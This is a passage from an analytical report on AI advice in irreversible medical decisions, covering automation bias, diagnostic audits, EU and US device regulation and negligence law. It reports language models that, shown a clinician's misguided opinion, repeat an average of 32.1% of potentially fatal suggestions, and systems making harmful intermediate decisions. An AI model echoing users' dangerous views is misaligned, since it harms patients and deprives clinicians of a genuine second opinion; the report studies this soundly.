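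The AI has moved these patients out of the range between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, where a test is worth doing. The clinician's net payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Whether that is an improvement depends on how we weigh the clinician's effort against the patient's health, and a patient facing an irreversible treatment would probably not weigh them equally.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, in their model, advice can't lower the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible conditions, such as cancer and no cancer. However, the proof assumes that the clinician knows how reliable the advice is. The Cologne radiologists didn't, because the first ten suggestions had given them too good an impression of it. Real patients also rarely fit into two categories.

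Where harmful advice is possible, more informative AI advice can make decisions worse by discouraging clinicians from investigating, until the advice is informative enough to replace that investigation. Chen and colleagues recommend that hospitals record whether clinicians order fewer tests or review fewer records after seeing the AI's advice. A hospital that tracked only how often clinicians rejected the advice would not detect this harm.

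### Unsafe decisions behind correct diagnoses

Looking only at the final diagnosis can also miss what happened earlier in the case. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* reports an audit that replayed 300 cases in stages, giving each AI system only the evidence available at each stage. Clinicians rated a sample of the systems' decisions for potential harm.

In the cases from a Chinese cardiology department, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The figure was 76.2% for American cardiology admissions and 39.6% for a set of teaching cases, though the strongest models ran only on the Chinese cases. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, made a potentially harmful decision in 35.2% of its successful runs. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

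These are ratings of advice that no patient received, and potential harm is hard to rate. Ten raters judged the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was only slightly better than chance.

The audit also tested how systems respond to objections. After a system's first serious error, the researchers either told it only that its decision wasn't accepted and it should reconsider, or explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

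| | Told to reconsider | Given a reasoned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error fixed at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated risk within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A clinician who can only accept or reject advice is a weak safeguard if the AI stays involved in the case. Correcting the advice works much better, but a correction can go out of date. The systems seem to have kept applying some corrections after new test results had made them outdated, so a clinician who fixes one error should keep checking the AI's later advice.

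The researchers supplied these corrections themselves, so the results apply only after someone has noticed the error. The audit also cites a deployment in African primary care, where 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations got past clinicians into the final clinical notes.

### When overriding the AI does harm

The danger discussed so far is that clinicians accept bad advice. If the AI is right more often than the clinician, rejecting good advice may harm more patients than accepting bad advice does. These harms are also easy to overlook, because when a patient suffers after a doctor overrules the software, it looks like an ordinary medical error.

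The evidence in favor of the AI is now strong. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system that Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and that it revises its ideas as the results arrive.

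EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, which included real patients already treated in an emergency department. An OpenAI model matched the doctors and often did better.

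If the AI's and the physician's errors on the hard cases were independent, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 of every 100 such cases, and the reverse would be true in about 6. A physician who always trusted their own judgement would therefore reject almost nine correct AI diagnoses for each wrong one they corrected.

More generally, let a be the chance that the AI's advice is right. Suppose the clinician corrects a share s of its wrong advice and mistakenly rejects a share r of its right advice. If both mistakes are equally bad, the clinician's review improves the result only when

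s × (1 − a) > r × a

If the AI is right 83% of the time, a clinician who corrects half of its errors but rejects more than about 10% of its correct advice will make more errors than the AI alone. Training radiologists to distrust AI could easily lead them to reject that much.

The answer changes when the mistakes aren't equally bad. Suppose the AI recommends an operation and the clinician can cancel it. We then multiply the left side by H and the right side by B, as in the threshold formula. If H is three times B, as in the dental example, the clinician can mistakenly cancel up to about 31% of the needed operations before the review does more harm than good. If B is larger than H, as it may be in a stroke, fewer mistaken rejections are acceptable than when the two are equal.

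### Why simulated cases don't settle who decides on surgery

MAI-DxO was tested on unusual cases, but it also led on the more typical ones, so its results shouldn't be dismissed. But a diagnosis is only one input to a decision about surgery. A surgeon can't tell from an average accuracy of 83% how likely the diagnosis is to be right for a particular patient. Even if the probability were 83% for every patient, it would be lower than many people would require for an irreversible step. Surgeons would need to know whether the system's confidence is well calibrated.

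The study also compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams. A patient who may lose a breast or a prostate normally sees specialists, who can examine the patient and the tissue. The study didn't measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients afterwards. The audit shows that a system can give dangerous advice before reaching the right conclusion.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments. The study should show whether the system's lead over physicians persists outside a simulation. To find out who should make the final decision on surgery, researchers would have to compare how patients fare when clinicians may override the AI freely and when they need a second opinion first.

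### Reading the image first

An obvious remedy is to have clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of this by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

The radiologists followed the altered recommendations in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's answer first. When they read the image first, they still changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. Forming an opinion beforehand seems to have protected them very little.

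Heat maps that showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both figures to about 17%. This is promising, but the radiologists always used the heat maps in their last reading, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also had only six radiologists, and half of the women had cancer.

Reading first also records what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's output. A screening programme could then allow the software to add suspicious areas but not to remove any the reader has already marked. In Taib and colleagues' study, such a rule might have kept sensitivity on the missed cancers near 71%, but it would also have given up the improvement on false alarms. That is probably worthwhile when the next step is a biopsy, but not when it is surgery.

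### Information in place of recommendations

In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a white paper from the British project Shared CAIRE, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) propose that AI should give clinicians information and not recommendations, at least until liability law changes. They had clinicians try several designs in simulated consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. The clinicians generally preferred a design that displayed relevant facts, such as the risk of the womb rupturing, without recommending anything.

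The clinicians' reasons were sensible. A recommendation might leave out what the patient wanted, or give a definite answer to a question that didn't have one. One clinician pointed out that the AI had not accounted for the patient's trauma from her last delivery. The clinicians also expected to be blamed if something went wrong, whether or not they followed the AI.

But the white paper mainly shows what clinicians prefer, not which design leads to better decisions. In the sepsis experiment, the most direct advice worked best, and vaguer advice confused some doctors. That experiment didn't directly test the proposal, since a list of options is still advice. The mammogram studies come closer, because Lunit's marks and scores are information, as are estimates of risk. Both seem to have misled clinicians, so removing the word "recommend" won't stop a number from influencing a decision.

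A probability still lets the doctor apply the patient's own threshold, as with early prostate cancer. The white paper also usefully suggests that hospitals shouldn't treat AI as a senior colleague and should tell clinicians what to do when they disagree with it. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing how confident the system is and making sure clinicians feel accountable for their own decisions.

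### An independent second review

A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers don't make the same mistakes. British screening normally has two people read each mammogram. Suppose that both work independently and that the woman comes back if either is worried. On the cancers that Lunit missed, a typical reader overlooked 29% alone and 61% with the program. The chance that both readers miss such a cancer is then:

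| | Both readers miss the cancer |
|---|---|
| Neither sees the AI's marks | 8% |
| One sees them | 18% |
| Both see them | 37% |

The true figures would be higher, since some cancers are hard for everyone to see. The table still suggests a simple precaution: show the marks to only one of the two readers. Using hidden predictions to trigger second opinions, as in the dental study of deep decay, is based on the same reasoning.

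AI can also be the second reviewer, but it has to form its view before seeing the clinician's. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of language models on 61 difficult cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis, but the share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's suggested next steps still rose from 20.3% to 53.8% once the models had seen those suggestions.

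Some of that agreement was useful, because the clinician was often right. When the researchers gave the models a misguided opinion instead, the models left out the correct diagnosis more often, and on average they repeated 32.1% of the suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal. A surgeon who explains the plan and then asks the AI whether it agrees may therefore get what looks like a second opinion but only repeats the surgeon's own. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition rate for potentially fatal suggestions to 5.3%.

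The number of reviewers who must agree should depend on the procedure that follows. One worried reader should usually be enough for a biopsy. A hospital might require two independent approvals for surgery, but more patients would then miss operations they need. If each reviewer approves 90% of the operations patients need, and their mistakes are independent, only 81% get both approvals. That loss is easier to accept when the reviewers can meet to discuss a disagreement and the patient can safely wait.

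## How law treats software that informs irreversible decisions

If clinicians often miss a program's errors, it is important to test the program thoroughly before they use it. In the European Union, the amount of testing depends partly on whether decisions based on the program could cause irreversible harm. Under American law, the first consideration is whether a clinician can check the program's reasoning. If a patient is still harmed, a court may have to decide whether the clinician was negligent.

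### Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices, including software, into four classes, from I (low risk) to III (high risk). The consultancy Johner Institute quotes the current wording of Rule 11, which covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is in class III if the decisions may cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health", in class IIb if they may cause a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, and in class IIa otherwise.

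All medical software must meet the same general safety requirements, but the amount of outside checking varies. A notified body is an independent organisation that checks devices before companies can sell them.

| Class | Check before sale | Regular safety report |
|---|---|---|
| I | The company certifies its own product | When necessary |
| IIa | A notified body audits the company and reviews a sample of its technical files | At least every two years |
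| IIb | The same, with a larger sample | Every year |
| III | A notified body reviews the file for every device | Every year |

Class III devices also need a clinical investigation (a study of the device in people), though COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) notes some exceptions. COCIR is the trade association for European makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products.

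### The class of a program that recommends extractions

Suppose a company wants to sell a program like the Aachen extraction model, which scores a tooth from an X-ray. Losing a tooth is permanent, so a needless extraction looks like an irreversible deterioration, which would put the program in class III. Rule 11 sets no minimum severity for an irreversible deterioration. Read literally, it ranks the loss of one molar above an illness that requires a month in intensive care but ends in full recovery.

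The company could reply that a "state of health" belongs to the whole person, and that losing one of 28 teeth does not worsen it in any sense that belongs in the same category as death. That argument is reasonable, but the program would still be in class IIb if an extraction counts as a surgical intervention, which it probably does.

A regulator could also put the program in class III because, if it wrongly advises the dentist to leave an infected tooth in, the infection can occasionally kill the patient. Rule 11 uses the phrase "may cause" without specifying how likely the harm must be, and almost any medical decision may cause death if enough goes wrong.

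Official guidance on the rule narrows this down, but could lower the class again. It uses a table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) that bases the class on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the software diagnoses or treats the patient, "drives" the clinician's decision, or only "informs" it. A program that drives a decision in a serious but not critical situation is in class IIa. So the same extraction program could be in class IIa, IIb or III, depending on whether one starts from the guidance, the surgery or the permanence of the loss.

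### The Commission's rewrite

The European Commission proposed a new wording in December 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that several current requirements are out of proportion to the risks, and that companies may respond by withdrawing devices or launching them late. An evaluation had found that fewer innovative and niche devices were available as a result, which also harms patients. Keeping a good stroke program off the market is a missed action, in the terms used for treatment decisions.

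The new Rule 11 puts software in class I by default and lists exceptions. Software is in class III if its output is for a "critical situation" in which the patient could die or get irreversibly worse. It is in class IIb if its output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or if it drives decisions in a critical situation. Class IIa covers software for non-serious situations, software that drives decisions in serious ones, and software that only informs decisions in serious or critical ones.

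The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the current rule leaves virtually no medical software in class I. The Commission says its changes would lower the class of some software, but COCIR doubts they would leave any software in class I, since even non-serious situations lead to class IIa. The exceptions also overlap, and when several apply, the software goes in the highest class. A program that informs decisions in a critical situation seems to fit both class IIa and class III.

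COCIR also complains that the new text doesn't make clear whether "risk of causing" refers to the software's output, the disease or the situation. The current rule covers what a *decision* may cause, which includes a needless operation. If the new version refers to the risk from the disease instead, a program that recommends an irreversible treatment for a harmless condition could get a low class. Apart from its mention of surgery, the rule would largely stop covering harm from wrong actions.

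### COCIR's counter-proposal

In April 2026, COCIR proposed replacing the distinction between informing and driving with a different one, which is whether a healthcare professional oversees the output. Leaving aside the Commission's separate provisions for informing and driving, the two proposals compare like this:

| Situation | Commission | COCIR, no oversight | COCIR, with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
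| Critical, with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration | III | III | IIa |
| Serious, with a risk of serious deterioration | IIb | IIb | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

Software that advises intensive care doctors to withdraw life support would move from class III to class IIa, because a doctor makes the final decision. A program that recommends extracting an infected molar would also be in class IIa if a dentist reviews its advice.

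Dental crowding is plausibly a non-serious condition, so a program that recommends removing healthy premolars to make room could be in class I, and the company could certify it without any outside check. But the extraction is just as permanent as one for an infected tooth, and the patient has less to gain from it.

COCIR's draft also seems to contain a mistake. It mentions the risk of a surgical intervention in the clause for software with oversight but not in the clause for software without it. Read literally, the draft would put software for a serious condition whose only listed risk is needless surgery in class IIa if a professional oversees it and in class I if nobody does. COCIR presumably did not intend this, because its summary table puts the unsupervised version in class IIb.

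COCIR considers its second version, which leaves out class III, better in substance. It says it kept class III in its main proposal to make negotiation easier.

### Whether oversight should lower the class

COCIR argues from the fact that software rarely harms anyone directly, because somebody has to act on its output. A professional who reviews the output first can stop a bad recommendation. If risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, a check that lowers the probability lowers the risk. COCIR adds that an inspector can establish whether a professional sees the output, and is able to reject it, before anyone acts on it. Whether software "informs" or "drives" a decision depends largely on how the company describes the software's purpose.

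There is also a case against putting this kind of software in class III at all. A clinical investigation can be a poor way to test a diagnostic program when researchers already have thousands of scans with known outcomes. COCIR points out that hardware making the same diagnosis of a stroke or melanoma would only be in class IIb. It found just three software products in class III in the EU's device database, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. This suggests regulators aren't applying the "irreversible deterioration" wording as literally as they could.

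Bitkom (2026), another trade body, likewise argues that software under meaningful human oversight should not automatically get a higher class.

The main objection to COCIR's rule is that it would settle in advance how much clinicians' review reduces the danger, which is an empirical question. A program would be in class IIa whether dentists caught 80% of its wrong recommendations to extract, leaving a fifth of the danger, or only 20%, leaving most of it. The mammogram studies suggest that clinicians sometimes catch far fewer errors than one would hope.

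COCIR says that oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective", but its definition covers two arrangements. A professional "in the loop" accepts or rejects each output. A professional "on the loop" doesn't confirm each one, but supervises the software's performance over time, for example with a dashboard that shows when its accuracy is falling. The second arrangement may be fine for software that suggests rehabilitation exercises, but it doesn't help a patient whose tooth has already been extracted by the time the dashboard shows a problem.

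The distinction might also be easier to get around with clever wording than COCIR hopes, because it depends on whether the output is *intended* to be used with oversight. A company can write in the instructions that it is, as easily as it can write "informs clinical management". Someone would then have to check whether a dentist with ten minutes per patient really reviews the output.

A lower class can also make oversight harder. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that a doctor who prescribes a drug can rely on it having met clear standards of safety and efficacy, while current approval of AI gives no comparable assurance. Moving life-support software from class III to class IIa would place more weight on the doctor's judgement while requiring less evidence to inform it. Under the same reform, the European Commission would also reduce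 notified bodies' involvement in checking class IIa and IIb devices, so class IIa status would give less assurance than it does now.

A sensible compromise would be to let clinicians' oversight lower the software's risk class only if the company has tested that oversight by giving clinicians wrong recommendations and measuring how many they catch. For an irreversible step, only review before the step should count. Such testing would cost companies more than adding a line to the instructions, but probably less than a full clinical investigation.

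### Oversight under the AI Act and the stage of the reform

COCIR takes its idea of oversight partly from the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI. According to Berz, the Act treats a medical device as high-risk if the device rules require a third-party check by a notified body. A program moved down to class I could therefore avoid both that check and the AI Act's oversight requirements.

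The Commission's proposal would go further by limiting the AI Act's application to medical devices. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants to delete that change because safeguards such as human oversight would no longer apply. If both this change and COCIR's proposed Rule 11 became law, human oversight would justify a lower risk class while the separate legal duty to provide for it became weaker, unless the device rules added their own duty. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that some national governments want the Commission to have broader powers to write such requirements.

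None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's health committee published its draft report on 1 July 2026, according to MedTech Europe (2026), and adopted its position in early December. The committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, and the national governments in the Council were still working on theirs. The two institutions must then agree on a text, so the old Rule 11 still applies to a company that wants to sell an extraction program today.

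### Decision support in the United States

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which puts it outside the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and must support a healthcare professional's decision. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

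The dentist's program fails the first condition because it analyses X-rays, so it is a device however well the dentist can check it. Software that analyses mammograms or biopsy slides is also a device. But a program that reads a man's written records and recommends removing his prostate could be exempt.

The FDA published new guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, counted as doing more than supporting a decision. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

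This leniency isn't obviously dangerous, since doctors in the sepsis experiment did at least as well with a single recommendation as with a list of options. But it should apply to few irreversible treatments, because waiting, testing again or a milder treatment is usually also appropriate. For example, "extract" isn't the only reasonable answer if a root canal could save the tooth. The risk is that the company decides whether other options are reasonable, and the patient may never hear of them.

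The guidance also changed how the FDA deals with urgent decisions and automation bias. In 2022 it treated both as reasons to think that software was replacing a clinician's judgement. It now considers them mainly under the fourth condition, because a clinician who has to act within minutes may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. That makes sense for a stroke, but it gives less protection to a patient with a slow disease, whose doctor may not check the advice even when there is time.

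None of the four conditions depends on whether a decision can be reversed, so advice to remove an organ can be exempt on the same terms as advice to change a cholesterol tablet. The FDA can still regulate exempt software if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must consider the likelihood and severity of harm, and permanence could count towards severity. But the FDA would have to make that finding about the particular software, whereas Rule 11 applies from the start. COCIR's proposal would bring European law closer to the American approach by giving more weight to the clinician's ability to check the advice.

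### Utah's prescription renewals

Another way to manage the risk is to let software act alone, but only on steps where an error would do limited harm. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state waived some of its rules to allow this. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The system can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

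Renewing a prescription is among the most reversible medical decisions. A doctor has already judged that the patient needs the drug, the patient has already taken it, and either of them can stop it later. Wrongly refusing a renewal can also do harm, since some patients become ill when they run out of tablets, but the system can pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

Still, Utah chose the drugs by type, and stopping a drug doesn't always undo its effects. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail since the last prescription, another few months of the wrong drug may do permanent damage. The review of 250 renewals is useful, but even if the doctors found no serious mistakes, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% by the 3/n rule from the coma studies. That rate might be tolerable for a mild drug that the patient can stop, but not for a step such as withdrawing life support.

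### When following or rejecting advice is negligent

In English law, a doctor isn't negligent just because a decision turned out badly. Berz describes the test courts apply, which comes from two cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion. Since *Bolitho* (1997), the practice must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject an accepted practice that lacks one.

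Courts also consider how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, the burden of taking precautions and the social value of what the defendant did. Berz stresses that this is "not a formula", but the factors are much the same as those in the treatment threshold. Permanent harm is more serious, so a reasonable doctor should do more to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to failures to act. In *Marriott* (1999), a court found a failure to refer a patient indefensible because tests were available, even though serious harm was unlikely.

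A dentist who pulls a tooth because software wrongly flagged it therefore has a weak defence if a responsible dentist would have tested the nerve first, since an inexpensive test was available and the extraction was permanent. The defence is stronger if the software's advice matched accepted practice and the examination supported it.

Cases where a doctor rejects good advice are harder. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that once machines were demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law would require doctors to use them in some fields. Berz disagrees, arguing that a doctor has a duty to use or follow AI only when an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge when its advice applies. A high average score isn't enough, because the doctor has to treat an individual patient and the system may perform poorly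 for a minority of patients.

Part of Berz's evidence is a study in which hospital models failed to detect up to two thirds of critical injuries. Such evidence is becoming less persuasive as systems such as MAI-DxO outscore physicians on hard cases. The argument about individual patients is stronger because it applies however high the average score is. But under Berz's standard, if a hospital is slow to endorse a good system, patients whom the system would have saved may have no claim against anyone.

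### Proving that the error caused the loss

A patient also has to prove that the negligence more probably than not caused the harm. This affects the two kinds of error differently.

Suppose a dentist negligently pulls a tooth because of a flag that is right 56% of the time, and no other evidence about the tooth survives. The chance that the tooth was savable is only 44%, so on those numbers alone the patient loses. Courts are reluctant to decide cases on bare statistics, and experts would normally have an X-ray to argue about. But an extraction destroys much of the evidence, so the records are unusually important. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control. To be able to defend an extraction, a dentist should keep the image, the program's score and version, and a note of why the tooth had to be removed.

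Harm from a missed action can be even harder to prove. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently failed to refer a man with a lump that turned out to be cancer. The delay cut his chance of a cure from about 42% to 25%, but he lost his case because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt referral. In England, a patient can therefore go uncompensated for a delay that takes away a less-than-even chance of recovery, even when the loss is permanent and the doctor was plainly at fault. A hospital that set its thresholds only to avoid lawsuits would give too little weight to patients like him.

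### What mock jurors think

American patients often bring such claims before a jury, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor's treatment harmed a patient. They varied whether the AI had recommended standard or non-standard care and whether the doctor had followed it. Participants judged doctors who gave standard care more favourably if the AI had recommended it. Doctors who rejected an AI's recommendation of non-standard care got no similar protection.

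*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) examined missed diagnoses. In one hypothetical case, a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent harm. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when no AI was used and 50% when the AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI's flags were false reduced the effect.

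Under these incentives, a radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag is in a worse position than one who never had the software. Radiologists may respond by following more flags, including false ones. That is fairly safe if the next step is another scan, but not if it is an operation. A hospital can reduce the pressure by recording how often the flags are false, since jurors seem to take this into account. In both experiments, individuals judged short written stories without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury discussion, so real verdicts could differ. In England, a judge decides such cases without a jury.

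### What to tell the patient

Even a correct recommendation can lead to a successful claim if the patient didn't properly agree to it. Under *Montgomery* (2015), British doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about material risks, which are those a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A small risk can be material if the harm is grave. Berz cites *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a surgeon should have warned a patient about a 1% to 2% risk of paralysis.

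Berz argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces the doctor's judgement, adds new risks because nobody can explain its output, or makes up for expertise the doctor lacks. Patients don't need to know how a neural network works, any more than how a drug acts on their cells. A dentist who would have left a tooth in without the score should tell the patient so, but one who had already decided to extract it before seeing the score probably has little to disclose.

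Berz also separates two kinds of doubt about a system. If doctors know that it performs worse for the patient's group, the extra risk of a wrong diagnosis may be material. If nobody has tested it on that group, doctors may have no duty to mention this. ArteraAI Prostate falls between the two. In its test, African American men in the low-risk category had a higher risk of metastasis than the category as a whole, but there were too few of them to establish a defect. A man deciding whether to put off surgery would probably want to know this, and a doctor could tell him in one sentence.

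When a treatment is irreversible, the lack of testing may matter to the patient even if no defect is known. He could try a tablet and stop, but with surgery he can act on the doubt only beforehand, by asking for a second opinion or waiting. Berz is right that too much detail about error rates can confuse people, but "nobody has tested this program on patients like you" isn't a technical detail.

The result in *Chester* gives some support to this view. The patient said that with a proper warning she would not have had the operation when she did, because she would have wanted to think about it and take further advice, but she didn't claim that she would never have had it. The risk would have been the same on a later day, but the House of Lords still found the surgeon liable for taking that choice away from her by not warning her.
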